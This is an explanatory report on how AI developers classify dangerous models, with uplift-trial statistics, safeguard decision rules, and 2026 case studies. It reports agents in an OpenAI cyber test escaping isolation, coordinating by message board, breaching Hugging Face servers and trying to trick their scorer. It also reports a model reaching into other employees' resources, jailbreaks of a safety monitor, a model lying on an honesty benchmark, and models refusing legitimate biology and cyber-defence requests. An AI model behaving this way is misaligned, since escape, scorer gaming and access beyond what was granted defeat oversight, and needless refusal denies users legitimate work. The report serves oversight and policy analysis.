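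A better test is usually more informative than a longer one. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign there is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark used to detect a 0.1% harm rate. But a high attack success rate doesn't make a test good at separating dangerous models from acceptable ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be much weaker evidence.

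Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a bad behavior, then projects how the largest of those probabilities grows as people send more prompts. The method could forecast behaviors across up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. This makes a small test much more useful, but only while real users' prompts resemble the ones in the test.

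### Safety margins

The margin *g*, the allowance for what evaluators missed, matters most when a model scores just below a threshold. AISI considers a low score a good argument that a weak system is safe, but says confidence in that argument should fall as results approach the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers need a large margin because better scaffolding could later make AI systems dangerous.

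Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it had no way to decide how large the buffer should be. Positive controls could help by measuring how much the evaluators' own methods miss. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, so that a model can't get far past a threshold before anyone notices.

### The biology uplift trial

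When the danger lies in what a model helps people do, testers also need to measure how people perform with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. There was reason to expect a large effect, since OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by one of the trial's researchers.

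Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such a doubling and a 50% chance of no effect. Learning only that the result was not statistically significant should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling to about 40%.

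Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate leans toward a modest benefit, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

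Hong and colleagues' intervals exclude a fivefold effect for these models and these novices, but not a twofold one. Excluding a fivefold effect is useful because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

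The type of task matters too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory, wrong choices of materials and method held novices back, not just a lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the DNA assembly task, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials used the wrong fragments, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 succeeded.

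Bad advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk. A developer that cited the trial to clear a 2026 model would be relying on a test of older, weaker systems.

### When uncertainty should trigger safeguards

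A developer still has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Let *P* be the probability that the model is dangerous, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected cost of *P* × C_fn. Applying them has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × C_fp. The developer should apply them when leaving them off has the higher expected cost, which is when *P* exceeds C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn). Engineers use the same rule to decide whether to approve a manufacturing process, as *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) explains.

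All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 100 models like the one under test, 20 are dangerous. The test has 80% sensitivity, so it catches 16 of them and misses four. It has 95% specificity, so it correctly clears 76 of the 80 harmless models. Four of the 80 models it clears are therefore dangerous, which means a model that passes still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever that chance is above 1%, so this model needs them even though it passed.

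A second clean result from an equally accurate, independent test would lower the probability to 1.1%, still slightly above the 1% cut-off. If both tests missed the same kinds of danger, the second would lower it by less. If a miss were only nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 10% and the first clean result would have been enough. The amount of testing needed also depends on the starting probability. With the 99-to-1 ratio, one clean test would be enough for any model that had less than about a 4.6% chance of being dangerous beforehand.

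The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent half, the cut-off in the example rises to about 2%. Developers also have more than two options, and each safeguard can have its own cut-off. Extra monitoring might be worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger, while withholding the model from everyone might be worthwhile only at 20%. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard currently has no stated probability, and publishing these cut-offs would supply one.

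### What false positives cost

Safeguards on a harmless model can do damage. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a model that refused to diagnose ordinary presentations of inherited metabolic diseases and to answer medical licensing exam questions. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic reports for its biology and chemistry filter, which is under 5% of sessions. The study could not establish whether that filter caused the refusals.

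In cybersecurity, a refusal can help the attacker. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional hackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload." Explaining that the user was on the defending team made a refusal more likely.

These costs depend partly on how well developers build the safeguards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models refused significant numbers of routine biology tasks while missing many concealed threats, because they reacted more to the wording of a request than to the biology. *BioTIER* (2026), which compared 52 models, concludes that models can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more across biology as a whole. More precise safeguards lower C_fp, so they become worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

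Developers can apply the same bound to false positives. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for biological design, refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. The upper limit on its refusal rate was 1.03%, so the test did not quite show that the rate was under 1%. The calculation treats the plans as independent, but they were variations on a fixed set of templates.

Labels can also stop being informative. In the illustrative example, the rule puts safeguards on all 100 models, including the 76 harmless ones that passed, so the test has no effect on the decision. Customers can learn from a "dangerous" label only that the developer was unsure. Developers can fix this by reporting the evidence and the precaution separately, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it restricted Astra before classifying it.

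### Who chooses the costs and who must prove the case

A developer loses sales and time to false positives, while the public would bear most of the harm from a false negative. A developer deciding alone therefore has an incentive to give false negatives less weight, relative to false positives, than the public would. A regulator might give them too much weight, because people will blame it for a catastrophe but probably not for research that never happened. For this reason, patients and defenders need a say in the decision, as do the people at risk from an attack.

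*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies now set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. It proposes a common minimum that any company could exceed. For misuse, the paper estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks each year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then compares the totals with and without AI. In cybersecurity, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. In biology, they find the evidence too thin to support a number.

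Nobody can reliably calculate the cost ratio, so somebody has to choose it, and the developer is poorly placed to do so alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that several groups deliberate over thresholds and that developers make an affirmative case for safety. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also calls for developers, independent evaluators and oversight bodies to work together on the points at which a company must stop or restrict a model. These groups would also need to agree on the starting probability before testing begins, because a developer could otherwise clear almost any model by assuming it was probably harmless.

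The burden of proof determines who benefits from a weak study. An uplift trial normally starts by assuming that AI gives no help. If the sample is too small, the result will probably not be significant, and the developer can say that nobody has shown a danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test starts by assuming that the ability is present, so a small sample leaves the developer unable to clear the model. This gives the developer, which controls the budget and the model, a reason to pay for a better test. The burden is reasonable for models near a threshold. A modest test can meet it for a clearly weak model, because the starting probability that the model has the ability is low.

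For very rare behavior, however, no feasible number of trials will be enough. Kaur argues that developers should then admit that clean results can't settle the question and say what other evidence they are relying on.

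## What do the known cases show?

Two cases from 2026, both involving OpenAI, are unusually well documented in public, though neither is a proven false negative. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own risk rating required. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. The attack shows that the protections around the test were too weak, but not whether OpenAI had underrated the models.

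### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It based the rating on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and a "Cyber Range" in which the model attempts complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

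OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lack the active defenses of a real target. The security company Irregular also found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate benchmark of multistage attacks. Although the evidence was mixed, OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule the ability out. The critics' complaint was about the steps that should have followed this cautious rating.

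To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required heavy users of risky features to verify their identity. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor. They found six universal jailbreaks, each of which defeated it on all six sample requests, and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. AISI built its own universal jailbreak in about 10 hours of manual work. That jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when given 200 tries per request.

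OpenAI still judged the risk low enough, "primarily because discovering such jailbreaks will be challenging." That reason is weak given AISI's 10 hours, although AISI's testers are specialists and OpenAI was also counting on catching and banning abusive accounts. If OpenAI was wrong, it overstated its safeguards. It did publish the figures that let outsiders make that criticism.

The public dispute was about a different protection, the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework calls for when a model with High cyber capability is in large-scale use inside the company. The worry is that a model able to hack might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. In the system card, OpenAI admits that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that every internal deployment of such a model needs these safeguards. OpenAI says it meant to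 require them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, read the requirement as unconditional. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Its spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

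OpenAI's reading has a basis in the framework, which mentions both conditions in its description of the risk but not in the requirement itself. But OpenAI announced this interpretation in the same document it used to launch the model. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its case is weak. It depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company concedes that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same system card, OpenAI says the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy." It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The center's experts may have been steering that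 work, so it doesn't prove that the model could operate alone for days.

OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to two capabilities of the same model. It treated cyber capability as present because it could not rule it out, but long-range autonomy as absent because it had not seen it demonstrated. If it had also tried to rule out autonomy, it would have struggled, because it did not consider its tests robust. The safeguards would then have applied under either reading of the requirement.

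OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for misalignment for five months, but only after the fact, and it says this monitoring would not have been good enough for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The case therefore depends on whether the requirement applied. If the critics are right that it did, this is a misapplied threshold, because OpenAI classified the model cautiously and then left out a protection that the classification called for.

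The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released. OpenAI promised in February to make its meaning explicit in a later version of the framework, and in August it announced a broader revision that would combine its safeguards for training and deployment. If OpenAI writes its own reading into the new text, that will settle future cases but won't show who was right in this one.

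### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It has 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of them. In July 2026 the company was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model of similar size, which it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work and gave some agents far more reasoning time than customers can get.

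That left isolation as the main protection. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a shared server running a commercial product called Artifactory, and they attacked that server. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the problem back to the spring.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left one another messages on the server, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
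| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server and probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
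| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again through another flaw and shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation |
| July 11–13 | Ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16–21 | Continued attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16; OpenAI received an alert on July 19, connected the two on July 20 and went public on July 21 |

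OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

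Some of this looks like honest error. In June and July the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI couldn't have patched in advance. The restart on July 7 is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew that agents in the same evaluation had taken over the server. It fixed the flaws it knew of and put agents back to work behind the repaired server, but the next escape used a different flaw. A careful developer would also have asked why its agents were attacking the server and whether they would try again.

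The attack therefore shows that the safeguards during testing were inadequate. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it. In its own experiments afterward, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production software and instructions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

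These are the company's own retrospective results, and they concern filters that existed only in the commercial version. The attacking agents ran without those filters, so Hugging Face got no protection from them. A developer could publish an accurate system card describing strong safeguards on its product while a weakly protected copy of the same model caused the damage.

To contain the problem, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down all work with the research model's family, except for one version that it found later, and on July 25 it ended training and use of the research model. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined how the agents had behaved from July 7 to 13. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish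 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Had OpenAI underrated the attacking models?

OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity. Several safety advocates, including Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, thought the attack met the company's definition of Critical. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the attack met that definition.

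A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston acknowledged room for doubt about whether this condition was met, because the agents may not have shown the most severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. The second condition is carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal.

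That doubt about severity doesn't affect the second condition, on which OpenAI's own technical report supports the critics' case. The report concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments." No human directed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI hadn't given the agents the goal of attacking it.

There are two reasons to hesitate before saying that the agents met OpenAI's definition. They depended heavily on credentials that people had left exposed online, which made the job easier. Hundreds of them also shared discoveries, and the definition refers to what "a model" can do without saying how many copies may work together. A strict reader could say that the agents met the definition only as a group. That would offer little reassurance, since anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many.

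OpenAI has never publicly designated the research model Critical. On August 7, more than two weeks after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical. On September 1, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not given the research model that designation. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the conduct in July did not meet the definition of Critical.

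A misclassification is therefore plausible but unproven. The research model may not have been fully classified yet, because the test was meant to measure its cyber ability. A rule that bases safeguards on a model's classification can't protect anyone while the model is still being classified. To cover that period, a developer has to protect the test as though the model might turn out to be at the highest level.

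Johnston also linked the attack to the February dispute. He told Nolan that OpenAI had argued then that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now." In the February system card, OpenAI had promised to strengthen monitoring of internal deployments before more capable models arrived. Yet OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs, where the attack began.

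The disputed rule might not have helped, even on the Midas Project's reading. It concerns large-scale internal use, and only a few staff used the research model. But METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, and OpenAI and its critics could also disagree in good faith about whether that counts as large-scale use.

### The cautious handling of Astra

OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7 because it could not rule out Critical capability, and it finished classifying the model afterward. It then gathered strong evidence of that capability. Astra broke into a hardened web browser and combined flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. In a test built around 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

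This evidence also helps in judging the July attack. The first route to Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the examples OpenAI described in detail came from browser software and one operating system. Accepting those as enough is a sensible reading of a vague threshold, since waiting for proof across dozens of systems would defeat its purpose. But if OpenAI reads the definition this broadly for Astra, it should explain why agents that broke through its own controls and into Hugging Face's production systems did not qualify.

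Caution slowed OpenAI's training. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks, delayed its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28, and kept some smaller experiments on hold after that. It released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

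After the attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol tried to attack surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, Astra did attack simulated outside targets in some runs of AISI's test, which had a different set-up. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's result alone would have concluded that the behavior had disappeared.

The Astra decision shows that a developer can act on an unresolved risk and accept some delay. It is weaker evidence that developers will do so under ordinary conditions. OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after disclosing an embarrassing security failure, when critics were already asking why it had not declared a model Critical. OpenAI also decided for itself that the new safeguards were sufficient and released Astra two days after announcing the classification.

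### Accusations against Google and xAI

Gallagher describes two disputes at other companies. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further tests and that these supported the release.

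Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week with a separate model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, Google spent a week pointing to an evaluation of the previous model. Google may have tested the system properly without publishing the results. Still, a false negative could arise this way if a developer changes a system but keeps its old classification.

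In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own.

If the published rule contained no exemption for coding models, xAI misapplied its threshold, though the threshold was for honesty and not a dangerous ability. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which met the rule by one point. When a score is that close to the limit, the choice of prompts and the number of trials can decide whether a model passes.

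### Why public cases understate the error rate

Misapplied thresholds are the easiest errors for outsiders to find, because a critic can compare a published rule with a published system card. The Midas Project could build its case against OpenAI largely from OpenAI's own documents. A capability the developer missed won't appear in any of its documents, and becomes public only if someone discovers it, uses it, and is caught or comes forward. The public record therefore probably underrepresents dangerous models that passed their tests, relative to disputes about wording.

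Even a serious incident can stay hidden. OpenAI didn't know about the breach of Hugging Face for a week. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and connected the two investigations when Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. A victim with poorer records might not have noticed anything. OpenAI's investigation also found that, in May, agents in an unrelated research run had used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. The public learned of this only after the much larger attack in July.

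Failures of internal models are especially hard for outsiders to learn about, because these models may never have a system card. Outsiders know about some misaligned actions by a model in internal use at OpenAI because the company chose to write about them. OpenAI replayed the situations with a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the actions, and judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one, the model logged into other computing resources assigned to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to get into those of other employees, without a good reason.

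Developers also have a motive not to find dangerous capabilities. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the same pressure discourages a company from reopening a decision after release, when raising the rating would also mean admitting that the earlier one was wrong.

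The clearest sign of a false negative would be a developer raising the rating of a model it had already released. OpenAI did not do this after the July attack. When it released Astra in September, it described Astra as its first model to reach Critical, so Sol's rating had stayed below that level.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because developers don't publish how many classifications they make, particularly for internal models, and nobody knows what share of the errors becomes public. Suppose, for illustration, that developers had made 100 classifications and outsiders had confirmed two false negatives. If half of all such errors become public, the likely total is about four. If only one in 20 does, it is about 40. Accusations don't count as confirmed errors either, because OpenAI may yet turn out to be right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

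## Who inside the company answers for the decision?

At OpenAI, the people who test a model or advise on its classification can't release it. The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, can recommend approving a release, running more tests or adding stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the decision and can reject the group's advice, and it also appoints the group's members.

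At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions, and the company's framework allows the board to reverse them. How well directors can use that power depends on what information they receive. If leadership sends them only a summary, they can check whether its argument is sensible, but not whether the evaluators tested a copy of the model that refused most questions.

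Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If one of those conditions later occurs and nobody reopens the classification, directors could use this record to ask why.

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has added points at which somebody must approve a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. However, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This could be loose wording in a blog post, but if it describes the new procedure accurately, the group is no longer guaranteed a place in the decision.

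It is also unclear how much independence OpenAI's testers have. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic is unusually clear about who is responsible. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% on whether it has a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the other eight scored zero. They also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto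 at most of the companies.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with strong unwritten practices could score badly. A named officer is also not necessarily independent. An officer who disagrees with the chief executive about a profitable model needs some way to take the disagreement to the board.

### An auditor who reports to the board

Large companies commonly have an internal audit department, which checks whether their controls work and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose the same for AI developers, whose auditors could examine parts of the safety process.

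| What auditors examine | What they would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behavior, and whether filters hold up under attack | Quickly, as attack methods and models change | High: needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
| The systems around it | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium: ordinary security auditors can do much of the work |
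| Governance | Release gates, escalation, the power to override controls, and board oversight | Slowest | Low: mostly extra procedure and reporting |

A developer that audits only its models, only its governance or only its systems will miss some kinds of mistaken clearance. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor reviewing the model's cyber tests would probably have found little to object to, because OpenAI had classified its cyber capability cautiously. A governance auditor could have asked when OpenAI adopted its narrower reading of the safeguard rule, who approved it, and whether anyone had objected. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor of OpenAI's systems could have tested whether an alert about agents taking over a server would reach somebody with the authority to stop the run.

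The company could hire its own auditors, outsource the work, or combine the two. In-house auditors expose fewer secrets to outsiders, but they depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but giving it access to model internals and security details adds another place they could leak from. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a Chief Audit Executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Unlike an ordinary corporate auditor, those specialists would know what a competent biology or cyber test looks like.

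Access also determines what auditors can conclude. They can learn from policies and organization charts that a release gate exists, but they need test logs, code and interviews with staff to find out whether anyone took it seriously.

An annual audit would be too slow on its own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals. For example, a company might review its governance once a year and the evidence for a classification before each major release. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from testing, and the auditors could become one more group that approves releases under deadline pressure.

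Reporting to the board gives auditors a way around the executives who made the decision, but it doesn't ensure that the board will investigate. The Chief Audit Executive proposes the audit plan and the board approves it, so directors could leave out a model they don't want examined. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve real independence at fast-moving, founder-led companies. Their paper is a design study, so it can't show that such audits would catch false negatives. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit.

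### When the developer rewrites its own rules

Auditors can hold a company only to its own rules, which the company can change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

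Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Another argument for removing the automatic pause is that it could reduce false negatives by easing the pressure Karnofsky described to find no dangerous capabilities, so that developers classify their models more honestly.

But it also makes an honest classification less useful. A developer could correctly conclude that its model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, then continue because a rival is close behind. The public would be no safer than if the developer had misclassified the model. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. A company that measures its risk relative to competitors could truthfully say that it is no worse than they are, but Stelling and colleagues, writing before the rewrite, warned that such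 comparisons could lead standards to fall across the industry.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in 2026 as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Much of the document dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company has good reason to revise a threshold at that point because it finally has a model to compare it with. But by then it also knows what it would have to give up under each possible wording. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, so a rewrite can strengthen the rules as well as weaken them.

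Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a log, which makes its changes visible but doesn't prevent them. A developer could also classify each current model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. For Anthropic's reworded CB-2 threshold, this would show whether any model met the old definition but not the new one.

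Sometimes a company can avoid a major step without rewriting its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause. A company that has promised only to consider pausing keeps its promise even if it decides not to pause.

### What employees can reveal

Employees may know about weaknesses in tests or safeguards that never appear in a system card. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites New York Times reporting on warnings from inside OpenAI. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.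 According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter about the company's security.

If the reporting is accurate, OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests looks more like carelessness than honest error. Employees had found the weakness and told people with the power to fix it. An internal audit department could have given them somewhere else to report it, and a record of the warning would have made it harder for executives to say later that nobody had foreseen the problem.

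Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written reporting channels into their frameworks. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations or about how the company applies its rules. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board, which matters because a channel is of little use if reports go to the person who made the decision. Employees also have to believe they will be protected, and three dismissals at OpenAI have given them reason to doubt it.

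### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) report the reasons the three say the company gave them.

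| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports being given | Employee's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Attack investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models' reasoning visible | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets |
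| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his repeated warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

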